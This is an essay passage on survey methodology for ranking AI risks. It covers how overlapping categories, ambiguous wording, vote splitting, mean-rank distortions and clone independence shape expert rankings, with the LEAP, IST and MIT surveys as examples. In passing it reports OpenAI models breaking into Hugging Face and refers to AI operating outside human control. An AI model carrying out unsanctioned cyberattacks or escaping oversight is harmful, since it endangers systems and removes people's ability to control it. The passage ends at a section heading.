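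People do not always exclude the specific parts when they answer a general question, however. Schwarz and colleagues also tried a version with three specific questions, about work, leisure and marriage, before the general one. The correlation between marriage and life satisfaction was 0.46 without a joint introduction and 0.48 with it. After several specific questions, people apparently took the general one as a request to sum up. A broad item such as "loss of control over AI" might therefore mean "everything else" on a list with one related item, and "all of the above" on a list with several. Participants in the study rated their own lives, so the results do not show how often risk experts interpret a broad item in either way.

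### A recent misreading in AI forecasting

A dispute over a survey on AI progress suggests that experts can also mistake one question for another. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks several hundred experts to predict how AI will develop. One early question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would then choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

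One of Yarrow Bouchard's three objections on the Effective Altruism Forum concerned the words "best matching", which the institute left out when it reported the result. Someone who expects AI to stall completely would have to choose the slow scenario, the nearest of the three, even if she thinks nothing in it will happen. Since every future has some nearest match, the phrase turns three loose descriptions into categories that cover every possible future without overlapping, but the categories are much wider than the descriptions.

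Bouchard also objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure that the candidate will win the election. The remaining objection was that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress, which could have raised people's answers. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought, on the contrary, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Readers evidently took the same description to mean very different levels of ability.

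A pseudonymous forum writer, titotal, then worked through the second objection in detail and found three separate questions:

- What is the chance that progress will be rapid?
- What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice in 2030?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030?

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. She thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the panel will mostly choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20 percent chance that it will do so by mistake if progress isn't. Her answer to the second question is then (0.23 × 0.90) + (0.77 × 0.20), or about 36 percent. For the third question, suppose she expects 86 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20 percent to choose it otherwise. Her expected share is (0.23 × 86) + (0.77 × 20), or about 35 percent.

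Even that last figure depends on how the institute scores the forecasts. LEAP uses squared error, which penalizes large misses heavily and makes 35 percent her best answer. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be 20 percent, the share she expects in the more likely case. As titotal remarks, few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey.

LEAP had asked the question about vote shares, but a footnote in its report described something closer to the question about the panel's choice, and the main text described the chance of rapid progress. From this, titotal inferred that many respondents had probably mixed up the questions too. The full question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what respondents were being asked. One respondent, the forecaster David Mathers, said he had misread it. His is the only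 confirmed case, so nobody knows how common the mistake was.

Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger of the institute discussed the criticism with titotal, and the team corrected the report. It now states that the average expert thinks 23 percent of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the question itself, arguing that people in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, which would make a direct forecast impossible to score, while the panel's votes can be counted. Karger added that the format separates an expert's own view from the group's, so an expert who would call any future "rapid" can still usefully forecast what everyone else will say. He also pointed out that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, so this question had little effect on them.

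There is a good case for scoring forecasts, but the vote-share question need not stand alone. titotal suggested first asking people for their own probabilities, then adding questions about the panel that the institute could score. The correction made the report match the question LEAP had asked, but it could not show which question each respondent had answered, so the 23 percent may average answers to different questions. A ranking of AI risks has the same weakness if some experts rank origins and others rank outcomes.

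### How far definitions, pilot interviews and follow-up questions help

A sentence or two of instructions can settle much of the ambiguity in a survey's wording. The instructions might tell respondents to count an incident under every label that fits, and to rank the labels by the number of deaths they expect over the next ten years. This specifies the inclusive reading and the criterion of expected harm, but those choices don't suit every purpose. A funder who wants to know where incidents begin, for example, would need the root-cause reading. Longer definitions also take more effort to read, and the length of LEAP's question may have contributed to the confusion.

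Respondents can also accept a definition and then fail to apply it. Tversky and Kahneman asked practising physicians to rank six conditions by how likely a patient was to have them. The instructions said that a patient could have more than one condition, but on average 91 percent of the physicians still ranked a combination of two symptoms above the less likely of the two. At the end of the questionnaire, Tversky and Kahneman asked whether the physicians had taken each symptom to be the patient's only one or one among several, and 60 of the 62 who answered said one among several. Most had therefore given a ranking that contradicted the inclusive reading they reported. This check is weaker than it looks, because the instructions had already given the physicians the correct answer.

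Pilot interviews can catch readings that a survey's designers didn't anticipate. The researcher gives a draft to a few people and asks them to explain how they understand each item and why they chose their order. An expert might say that she put systems failure last because "the really bad failures are misalignment anyway", and the researcher would know that the list needs work. But a handful of interviews can't show how common each reading will be in the full survey, and being interviewed may make people more careful than they would be alone. Marshall and Meins found that adults who thought aloud made fewer errors in judging people, though not in judging games of chance. LEAP's designers tested versions of their scenario question, but at least one skilled forecaster misread the final version.

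A follow-up question works best if it asks about concrete cases. In 1980 Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to suppose that the tennis champion Björn Borg reached the next Wimbledon final, and to rank several outcomes by likelihood. Seventy-two percent ranked losing the first set but winning the match as more likely than losing the first set, which it cannot be. To find out how people understood the outcomes, they showed 56 students the set-by-set results of imaginary matches and asked which outcomes each match fitted. Nearly all said that a match Borg won after losing the first set fitted the outcome "lose the first set". The exclusive reading was therefore unlikely to explain the rankings, although the students who sorted the matches were not the people who had ranked the outcomes.

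A survey of AI risks could ask the same people to rank the list and then read a few short incidents, such as the failure at the water company and the break-in by the hospital's AI agent. They would mark every label that fits each incident, then say which label or labels they had in mind for such cases when they ranked. Asking after the ranking avoids suggesting how to read the labels, though some people may remember their method as more consistent than it was.

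With these answers, the researcher could group respondents by reading and check whether those who used the same one still disagree, but she could not convert one kind of ranking into another. An expert who used the exclusive reading has compared cyberattack, systems failure and misalignment only as they occur alone. That ranking leaves out the other 52 incidents, and misalignment might play a part in 38 of them or in none. To find out, the researcher would have to ask again with the reading fixed, or ask about the combinations.

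## How splitting or merging categories changes the combined ranking

Even when every expert reads the items the same way, the combined ranking depends on how the survey's designer divides the list. Cyberattack and disinformation can be two items or one item called misuse. That choice can change which risk comes first without any expert changing her mind.

### Vote splitting among first choices

Suppose 100 experts rank two risks, misuse and misalignment, and the researcher counts their first choices. Sixty put misuse first and 40 put misalignment first. The researcher then replaces misuse with its two main forms, cyberattack and disinformation. Of the 60 experts who put misuse first, 32 now choose cyberattack and 28 choose disinformation. Misalignment now leads with 40 first choices, although 60 experts still rank both forms of misuse above it.

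This is vote splitting, in which similar items take first-place support from each other because they are listed separately. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 1934 race for governor of Oregon. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne, then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes to Zimmerman's 95,519 and Dunne's 86,923, although the two Republicans together had nearly 60 percent of the vote. The totals don't prove that either Republican would have won alone, since some of Zimmerman's voters may have preferred Martin to Dunne.

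In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, the economist Nicolaus Tideman (1987) recalls running for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, to split the vote, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. A survey designer can accidentally split the votes for a risk in the same way by dividing it into similar categories.

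Merging items has the opposite effect. A respondent who reads the items inclusively might count 64 of the hundred imagined incidents as systems failures, 58 as cyberattacks and 44 as misalignment, which puts misalignment last on her list. Whichever two items the designer merges, the merged item comes first. Merging misalignment with cyberattack gives an item that covers 80 incidents (58 + 44, minus the 22 that fit both labels), so it ranks above systems failure. Merging misalignment with systems failure gives one that covers 78 and ranks above cyberattack. Merging systems failure with cyberattack gives one that covers 94 and ranks above misalignment.

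### How mean rank can reward a split

Using mean rank would have avoided the vote splitting in the survey of 100 experts. Misalignment is first for 40 experts and third for 60, so its mean rank is (40 × 1 + 60 × 3) / 100 = 2.2. Cyberattack and disinformation both have lower, and therefore better, mean ranks, no matter how the 40 experts who rank misalignment first order the other two.

But mean rank can err in the other direction. Suppose 45 experts consider misuse the greater risk and 55 choose misalignment. The designer splits misuse into two parts, A1 and A2, and every expert ranks them consecutively, with A1 ahead. The 45 experts rank A1 first, then A2, then misalignment, and the 55 rank misalignment first, then A1, then A2. The Borda count, which gives the same order as mean rank, awards 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third.

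| Item | Points from the 45 | Points from the 55 | Total | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 90 | 55 | 145 | 1.55 |
| Misalignment | 0 | 110 | 110 | 1.90 |
| A2 | 45 | 0 | 45 | 2.55 |

A1 comes first, although 55 of the 100 experts think misalignment is worse. An item earns a point each time an expert ranks another item below it. A1 gets 45 points for being ranked above misalignment and another 100 for being ranked above A2, the other half of the same category. Misalignment can earn points only from the 55 experts who think it is worse.

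The distortion depends on how much the experts agree about which of the two parts ranks higher. If half rank A1 above A2 and half do the reverse, each part gets 45 + 50 = 95 points and misalignment ranks first with 110. A1 overtakes misalignment only when more than 65 experts rank A1 above A2.

Finer splits make the problem worse. If the designer divides misuse into *k* parts and all the experts rank the parts consecutively and in the same order, the top part gets 45 + 100(*k* − 1) points and misalignment gets 55*k*. With enough parts, even a small minority can put a form of misuse first. Suppose only 10 experts fear misuse more than misalignment, and the list has ten forms of misuse. The top form gets 10 + 900 = 910 points, and misalignment gets 90 × 10 = 900. A designer who specialises in misuse might easily list ten forms of it simply because she knows the subject well.

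### What top-three shares reveal about related items

In a top-three question, each expert can count towards three shares, so the shares can add up to 300 percent. Adding the shares of two items double-counts experts who chose both, so the sum can exceed the percentage who chose at least one.

Suppose 30 percent of experts chose cyberattack and 25 percent chose disinformation. The share who chose at least one is the sum of the two shares minus the share who chose both, but survey reports often leave out that last figure. Without it, a reader can only place the answer between the larger share and the sum, or 100 percent if the sum is higher. Here the answer is 30 percent if everyone who chose disinformation also chose cyberattack, and 55 percent if nobody chose both. For shares of 70 and 60 percent, the range is 70 to 100 percent, because at least 30 percent of the experts must have chosen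 both.

These limits can be too wide to show which concern is more common. If 40 percent of the experts in the first case chose misalignment, the shares don't show whether more of them named misalignment or at least one form of misuse. A researcher who has the individual answers can count how many experts named each.

When a list has four or more related items, the limit of three choices helps a little in estimating how many experts chose at least one of them. If 30 percent of experts choose each of four forms of misuse, that makes 120 choices per 100 experts. Each expert can choose at most three, so at least 40 percent must have chosen one or more.

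Even an exact count wouldn't show how a single misuse item would have ranked. An expert who chose both cyberattack and disinformation would need only one choice for misuse and would probably use the other on a different item, raising that item's share. Another expert might rank cyberattack fourth and disinformation fifth, and so choose neither, but still put misuse as a whole in her top three.

### Luce's rule and the red bus

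Adding up first choices is more promising because each expert has only one, but it works only if similar items take support only from each other. Choice theorists have argued about this since 1959, when the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that each option *x* has a fixed strength *v*(*x*), and that the chance of someone choosing it is *v*(*x*) divided by the total strength of all the options available. As *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) explains, Luce's rule means that the ratio between two options' chances of being chosen doesn't depend on what else is available.

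The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's rule in 1960 with an example about records. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2019) reproduces it. A listener chooses a Debussy quartet over a Beethoven symphony three times in five. The symphony comes in two recordings, by the same orchestra under different conductors, and he likes them equally. Under Luce's rule, Debussy has a strength of 3 and each Beethoven recording has a strength of 2. With all three records on offer, the rule predicts that his chance of choosing Debussy falls from 3/5 to 3/(3 + 2 + 2) = 3/7. He would then usually choose Beethoven, just because the shop stocks a second recording.

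It seems more natural that he would still choose Debussy three times in five and each Beethoven recording one time in five. Kruis and colleagues note that later experiments with similar choices supported this intuition.

Economists often illustrate the problem with buses. In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), a traveller is equally likely to take a train or a red bus, and then a blue bus becomes available. If the colour doesn't matter to her, Luce's rule gives each option a probability of one third. Intuitively, though, she should take the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), who use a yellow bus and a red one, call this mismatch the main shortcoming of Luce's model.

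Suppose half the experts in a survey of AI risks name misalignment as the greatest risk and half name cyberattack. The designer then splits cyberattack into attacks on power grids and attacks on hospitals, which the experts consider equally serious.

| | Misalignment | Attacks on power grids | Attacks on hospitals | Both attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If experts follow Luce's rule | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
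| If experts choose as Debreu expected | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The second row shows ordinary vote splitting. Misalignment goes from a tie with cyberattack to a two-to-one lead over each kind of attack, and adding the two attacks' shares together restores the tie. In the first row, the same addition makes cyberattack look twice as important as misalignment. Adding first-choice shares therefore undoes a split only if the experts chose as Debreu expected.

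In 1972, Amos Tversky proposed an explanation for Debreu's pattern. In his model, a person thinks of a feature that matters to her, removes every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option remains. An expert who starts with hostile human intent removes misalignment and then has to choose between attacks on power grids and attacks on hospitals. An expert who starts with loss of control over AI removes both kinds of attack, so listing more kinds would not change her choice.

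However, adding a similar option can sometimes increase support for an existing one. Kruis and colleagues describe an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which people chose between six dollars and a nice pen, and 36 percent took the pen. When the researchers also offered another group a less attractive pen, only 2 percent chose it, but 46 percent took the nice pen. Neither Luce's rule nor Debreu's pattern can produce that rise. Adding a minor form of cyberattack to a list of risks might likewise make a major one stand out, although choosing a reward is very different from judging a catastrophe.

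### Independence of clones

If a researcher has complete rankings, she can use a counting method that is less sensitive to how the designer divided the list. Tideman turned the problem behind his school election into a formal test for such methods. He defined a set of clones as two or more candidates, but not all the candidates, such that no voter ranks an outsider between two members of the set or level with any of them. A method is independent of clones if it meets two conditions whenever clones are on the ballot:

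- A clone wins if and only if some member of its set wins after one member leaves the ballot.
- A candidate outside the set wins if and only if that candidate also wins after any one clone leaves the ballot.

A1 and A2 are clones because all 100 experts rank them next to each other. Mean rank fails the test because A1 wins when A2 is on the list but loses to misalignment by 55 to 45 when A2 is removed. Counting first choices also fails, because misalignment beats cyberattack and disinformation when both are on the list but would lose to either one if the other were removed.

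Tideman examined 13 existing methods and found only two that passed, both with other defects. One was the alternative vote, also known as instant-runoff voting. It removes the candidate with the fewest first choices, transfers those votes to each voter's next choice, and repeats this until one candidate has a majority. In the survey where 60 experts favor the misuse risks, the method removes disinformation first. Its 28 votes transfer to cyberattack, which then beats misalignment by 60 to 40. The method's main defect is that it can reject a candidate that would beat every other candidate head to head.

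Tideman's own proposal, ranked pairs, avoids that defect. The researcher uses the complete rankings to compare each pair of items, then sorts the results by the size of the majority. She fixes each result in the final order, starting with the largest majority, and skips any that contradicts the results already fixed.

When 45 experts fear misuse more and 55 fear misalignment more, the method works as follows:

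1. A1 beats A2 by 100 to 0, so A1 must come above A2.
2. Misalignment beats A1 by 55 to 45, so misalignment must come above A1.
3. Misalignment beats A2 by 55 to 45, which fits the order so far.

The final order is misalignment, A1, A2, so the majority's greatest concern is back in first place. The 100 votes for A1 over A2 now determine only the order of those two. Under mean rank, they also moved A1 above misalignment.

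Sometimes the results contradict each other. In one of Tideman's examples, *w* beats *x* by 11 votes, *v* beats *w* by 9, and *x* beats *v* by 7. The two larger majorities place *v* above *w* and *w* above *x*, so ranked pairs ignores the third result. Ties between majorities caused a few failures in the original version of the method. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) added a tie-breaking rule that removed them.

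Tideman's test doesn't check whether the right clone wins. Berker and colleagues give a 12-voter example in which instant-runoff voting elects one of two clones even though nine voters prefer the other. A survey could similarly be right that some form of misuse is the top risk but name the wrong form. Ranked pairs with the tie-breaking rule also passes a stricter test that covers the choice between clones.

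### Why overlapping risks are not true clones

Overlapping risks often fail to meet Tideman's definition of clones, which requires them to be next to each other in every ranking. Among the hundred imagined incidents, systems failure and misalignment have 30 in common, more than any other pair. Yet a respondent who accepts those numbers ranks cyberattack between them on the inclusive, root-cause and final-event readings alike. If even one expert does this, systems failure and misalignment are not clones, and the guarantee no longer applies.

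One expert's ranking can make the result depend on which of two similar categories a survey keeps. Suppose 50 experts rank cyberattack first, systems failure second and misalignment third, while another 50 rank them in the reverse order. One more expert ranks cyberattack first, misalignment second and systems failure third. Cyberattack and systems failure are next to each other in 100 of the 101 rankings, so a survey designer might reasonably decide to keep only one of them. Cyberattack would beat misalignment by 51 to 50, but systems failure would lose to it by the same margin.

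In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) uses this pattern to prove that no method can be fully independent of near-clones if it follows the majority when only two items remain. He then tries a weaker requirement, that removing at least one of the two near-clones doesn't change the winner, except that one near-clone may replace the other. With three items, ranked pairs meets this requirement whenever it produces a single winner. With four or more, both ranked pairs and instant-runoff voting can fail it, even when only a tiny share of voters separates the near-clones.

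These failures are possible but not typical. Delemazure looked at 1,070 sets of rankings from local elections in Scotland and found no perfect clones, even though parties often put up several candidates. He found many near-clones, meaning pairs of candidates that at most 20 percent of voters had ranked apart. The ranked pairs method met the full requirement for 94 percent of these near-clones, compared with 84 percent for the Borda count. In experiments where groups of five people ranked four similar statements written by an AI model, the figures were 83 and 71 percent. Researchers who already have complete rankings would therefore benefit from calculating the ranked pairs result alongside the mean ranks and looking more closely at any item whose position changes.

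No counting method can correct for a split that changes each expert's own ranking. In an election, a voter may like two similar candidates equally well, but part of a risk usually does less harm than the whole. Suppose all 100 experts expect misuse to kill 50 people, 30 through cyberattacks and 20 through disinformation, and expect misalignment to kill 40. If misuse is a single item, everyone ranks it first. If the survey designer splits it into cyberattacks and disinformation, everyone ranks misalignment first. Both rankings are correct and the experts agree completely, so the result depends only on how the designer divided the categories.

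### Correct rankings and correlated risks

Overlap can also mislead people who use a correct ranking to decide how to spend money. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, criticises the common practice of ranking ways to reduce risk and funding them from the top down until the money runs out. He argues that this doesn't reduce risk as much as possible when the benefits of different options are uncertain but correlated, as they often are. The scoring systems he criticises include ones for terrorism, environmental hazards and weaknesses in computer systems.

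Suppose a funder expects 100 AI incidents, 50 started by human attackers and 50 by misaligned AI systems. Three programmes cost the same, and the funder can afford two.

| Programme | Attacker incidents it stops | Misalignment incidents it stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup systems for hospitals and utilities | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Defences against human attackers | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Safeguards against misalignment | 0 | 45 | 45 |

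The order in the table is correct, and a funder with money for only one programme should buy the backup systems. But the other two programmes together would stop every incident that the backup systems would, so the best pair is the bottom two. They stop 48 + 45 = 93 incidents, while the top two stop 60 + 48 − 30 = 78.

Programmes' failures can also be correlated. Suppose two programmes rely on the same untested monitoring tool, which has a 50 percent chance of working. If it works, one stops 22 incidents and the other stops 20. A third programme uses an unrelated method, also with a 50 percent chance of working, and would stop 18 if it works. Funding the first two would stop 21 incidents on average, with a 50 percent chance of stopping none. Funding the first and third would stop 20 on average, with only a 25 percent chance of stopping none. Many funders would accept the slightly lower average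 to halve the risk of complete failure.

Cox recommends choosing the best combination of options, as investors do when they build a portfolio. This takes more information than a ranking provides. If a funder had one programme for each of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains and could afford three, there would be 2,024 possible combinations. A computer could compare them quickly, but someone would first have to estimate how much the programmes overlap and how likely they are to fail together. Experts give neither estimate in a forced ranking.

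## What two 2026 surveys show

Two surveys published in 2026 can be used to look for these effects in real answers. In both, researchers asked people to choose three AI risks from a list and to rate some risks separately. One survey went to people who work in US national security, the other to AI experts in 37 countries.

### What national security practitioners fear most

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87 percent of them were serving or had served in the US government. The team invited 350 people through professional contacts and recommendations, and warns that the sample may overrepresent people who already consider AI an important policy issue.

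Respondents answered most questions by ticking one or more options. For the others, they ranked their top three, rated items on a scale, divided 100 points among options or estimated a probability. One of the ranking questions was about threats from AI to US national security, and four threats led the results.

| Threat | Share who ranked it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons | 72% |
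| Automated disinformation and narrative manipulation | 51% |
| Cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems | 39% |
| Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems | 39% |

These threats can overlap. Suppose a foreign intelligence service finds a flaw in a popular chatbot and uses it to feed voters false stories before an election. This is adversarial misuse because the service intends harm, and disinformation because the false stories do the damage. It also depends on a cybersecurity vulnerability in an AI system. A respondent who fears this scenario most could use all three of her choices on it, while a colleague with the same fear could choose only disinformation and use his other two on unrelated threats.

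The shares for adversarial misuse and disinformation add up to 123 percent, so at least 23 percent of respondents ranked both in their top three. Between 72 and 100 percent ranked at least one of them there, and the published figures don't narrow that range, so up to 28 percent may have left out both.

Adversarial misuse would still have ranked first if IST had counted everyone who chose either threat, but it might not have if IST had split it into two items. It combines biological and cyber weapons, which another survey might list separately. If half of the people who chose it were thinking only of biological weapons and the other half only of cyber weapons, each new item would get 36 percent, and disinformation would rank first with 51 percent.

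Merging overlapping threats could change the order below first place. If the list had treated disinformation as a form of misuse, at least 23 percent of respondents would have had a spare choice. Those choices could have broken the tie between vulnerabilities and loss of agency, or moved a lower-ranked threat up.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't list overlapping options as a limitation of their survey, but two limitations they do list are relevant. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top. They also say that fixed answer formats may have made it harder for people to express views on the causes and mechanisms of risk. In the chatbot example, the vulnerability, the misuse and the disinformation are steps in a single mechanism, but respondents had no way to say so.

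At the launch, Tkeshelashvili pointed out that the survey had closed just before news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*); the last answers came in a day before the news. Respondents therefore ranked "adversarial misuse" before they had heard of a major cyberattack that no human adversary had directed. Some might now include such attacks under "cyber weapons", and others might look for a different item.

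### Overlap in the military, nuclear and cyber questions

IST also asked respondents to rank their top three concerns about the military use of AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published an average score for each concern, counting three points for a first place, two for a second, one for a third and none otherwise. They call this score a mean rank, but unlike an ordinary mean rank, a higher score means greater concern.

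Ranking concerns by a score like this can produce a different order from ranking them by the share of people who chose each one. If 60 percent of respondents rank one concern third, its average score is 0.6. If 25 percent rank another concern first and nobody else chooses it, its score is 0.75. The first concern scores lower even though more than twice as many people chose it, so readers need to know which figure each survey used before comparing their results.

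The highest-scoring concern was that AI would speed up military decisions beyond what human commanders can control. Lethal weapons that act without human authorization came next, followed by adversaries' AI eroding US technological superiority. Algorithmic and system failures that cause unintended escalation scored lower. However, if a faulty algorithm misread a radar signal and launched a strike before any commander could step in, respondents would choose either system failure or the speed of decisions, depending on whether they focused on what went wrong or why nobody stopped it. The lower score for system failures therefore doesn't show that respondents thought them unlikely or harmless.

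Two optional sections, one on nuclear weapons and one on cybersecurity, each included another top-three question, which 42 people answered. In the nuclear section, the leading risks were wrong or ambiguous AI recommendations, automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) under time pressure, and limited transparency. A single false alarm could involve all three if an AI system wrongly warned of a missile attack and officers with minutes to decide trusted the warning without being able to see how the system had reached it.

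In the cybersecurity section, respondents most often chose attacks that come faster than defenders can respond, a lower barrier for unskilled attackers, and the volume of AI-generated attacks. A single AI tool that automates hacking could cause all three problems.

The published shares show that many people chose related items. The shares for any three items add up to the average number of those items each person chose. If *p* is the share of people who chose at least two, that average cannot exceed 1 + 2*p*, because everyone else chose at most one and nobody chose more than three. The shares for the three nuclear risks add up to 1.76, so *p* must be at least 0.38.

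| Related items | Shares | Minimum share who chose at least two |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial misuse, disinformation, vulnerabilities in AI systems | 72%, 51%, 39% | 31% |
| Wrong recommendations, automation bias, limited transparency in nuclear systems | 62%, 62%, 52% | 38% |
| Speed, lower barrier to entry and volume of cyberattacks | 70%, 68%, 57% | 47.5% |

Respondents may reasonably choose two related items if they think each deserves attention, but this makes the order hard to use. In their written answers, respondents to the nuclear section mostly feared accidental use of nuclear weapons after an AI error, a misreading or faked data. The ranking lists parts of that scenario separately and doesn't show how often they would occur together.

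Another question, similar to the list of systems failure, cyberattack and misalignment, was about the greatest security risk from interconnected AI systems. The most common answer was cascading systemic failure. A cascade is a way for a failure to spread, and it can start with an attack, a misaligned agent or an ordinary fault, so respondents who chose this answer may have disagreed about what would start one.

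### Separate ratings in the same survey

The people who answered the cybersecurity section also rated five AI-enabled cyber capabilities one at a time, on a scale from low to critical risk.

| Capability | Share who rated it critical |
|---|---|
| Finding software flaws and turning them into weapons | 52% |
| Social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access | 35% |
| Reconnaissance, or gathering information about a target | 25% |
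| Novel attack techniques | 23% |
| Content analysis for automating threats | 10% |

These capabilities overlap as well. A criminal gang might use AI to study a company, trick an employee into opening a file, and then exploit a flaw in the company's software. But a respondent who fears such an attack can rate every capability involved as critical. The five shares add up to 145 percent, out of a possible range of 0 to 500.

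Pasek and Krosnick warned that many people give every item the same score when asked for ratings. Some respondents may have done so here, but the gap between 52 and 10 percent shows that many did not. The ratings also show that 90 percent considered the discovery of software flaws a critical or high risk. A ranking can't show this, because an item can come first even if everyone considers it minor.

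The figures of 52 percent for software flaws and 72 percent for adversarial misuse can't be used to rank how much practitioners worry about each. The 52 percent represents about 22 people, mostly cybersecurity specialists, who judged how dangerous one capability is, while the 72 percent comes from the whole sample, who were choosing priorities from a list. The two questions also overlap, because hostile states that use AI to find software flaws are misusing it.

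Rating items separately doesn't show how respondents interpreted them, either. Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the survey, said at the launch event that she was surprised by the low figure for content analysis, because AI models are very good at it and attackers already use it. Respondents may have thought it less harmful than the other capabilities. But attackers analyse a target's messages mainly to help with reconnaissance and social engineering, which had their own items, so respondents may instead have counted that harm only under those items.

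Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. Yet only 39 percent put "humans gradually ceding agency" among their top three threats. The two descriptions aren't identical, but several respondents wrote that they expected humans to lose control gradually as their oversight weakened. The top-three result doesn't show whether the other 61 percent dismissed this threat or ranked it fourth.

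### How the MIT study measured severity

The second survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at MIT FutureTech, the University of Queensland and other institutions. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the initial 272 experts completed all three.

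The method offers some protection against experts reading the same definition differently. An expert who has misunderstood a definition may notice when she sees how her colleagues explain their scores. She can then change her answer, so some disagreements that come only from wording may disappear before the final round.

The experts rated the severity of each risk over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Written examples in ten areas of harm explained the levels. Substantial harm, the middle level, included events with 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or losses of at least $100 billion.

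If an expert assigns 10 points to negligible harm, 20 to minor, 30 to substantial, 20 to severe and 20 to catastrophic, her mean severity is (0.10 × 1) + (0.20 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.20 × 4) + (0.20 × 5) = 3.2. The researchers averaged such answers across everyone who rated the risk. Each expert rated only the risks she knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

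Respondents also gave two sets of ratings. One assumed business as usual, with no additional measures against AI risks, and the other assumed that governments and organisations would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. Under business as usual, three risks tied for first place.

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% |
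| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The typical risk scored 0.44 points lower under the assumption of pragmatic measures, a difference almost nine times as large. The order of the five is therefore weak evidence of which is worst, and it changes under a different criterion. MIT's *Severity Rankings* web page sorts the risks by their catastrophic share by default. On that measure, competitive dynamics drops from a tie for first to below power centralization, but the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, running from 12.0 to 21.6 percent for competitive dynamics and from 12.1 to 24.8 percent for power centralization.

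Experts gave nearly identical scores to dangerous capabilities and to weapons and cyberattacks, as we would expect if many of them had the same disasters in mind for both. The scores don't prove that they did, because different disasters can be equally severe. But the rating format allowed both categories to reach the top, which a forced ranking without ties would have prevented.

### What the experts' written reasons reveal

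The experts' comments are more direct evidence that they did not keep the categories separate. Three of the 24 risks concern falsehoods. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, defines "false information" as errors that AI systems spread inadvertently. "Disinformation" is people using AI to manipulate politics, opinion or behaviour. "Loss of consensus reality" is personalised falsehoods that leave people seeing only what matches their beliefs.

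One expert justified a high severity score for false information by citing scam losses, which the expert estimated at about $10 billion a year in Australia alone. But scammers deceive people deliberately, and the list has a separate item for fraud and scams. Another expert, writing about loss of consensus reality, cited China, Russia and the United States using AI-generated media to push disputed narratives and sow distrust. That example fits the definition of disinformation at least as well.

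A similar example links misalignment and cyberattacks. In the third round, the researchers showed participants an AI-generated summary of comments on AI that pursues its own goals. According to the summary, one expert expected that advanced models could enable "sophisticated, sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure". Anyone who read this before settling on a misalignment score was reminded to count cyberattacks. Feedback helps Delphi participants agree on a definition, but it can also spread one participant's broad reading of a risk to the rest.

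These are a few comments from a large survey, and the researchers chose the published excerpts partly for their clarity, so the comments don't show how common such readings were. Independent ratings allow the same event to count towards several categories, so the experts did nothing wrong.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If the same catastrophe counts towards several risks, readers who combine these scores could greatly overestimate the chance of any catastrophe. The researchers caution that they did not ask for this combined probability and that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

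The study describes its categories inconsistently. Its supplementary material says that the taxonomy "was designed to be mutually exclusive" and that experts needed clearly distinct risks, but the study also lists overlap among its limitations.

The researchers also explain why they did not divide the risks more finely. The category "Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, includes both national programmes for autonomous weapons and individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools. Separating such cases would have lengthened an already long survey, in which experts rated severity under two scenarios and judged the vulnerability of many groups and 14 sectors of the economy. Coarse categories can still overlap, however. Merging the three items about falsehoods into one would have shortened the survey and removed the overlap between them.

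### How merging could change the top concern

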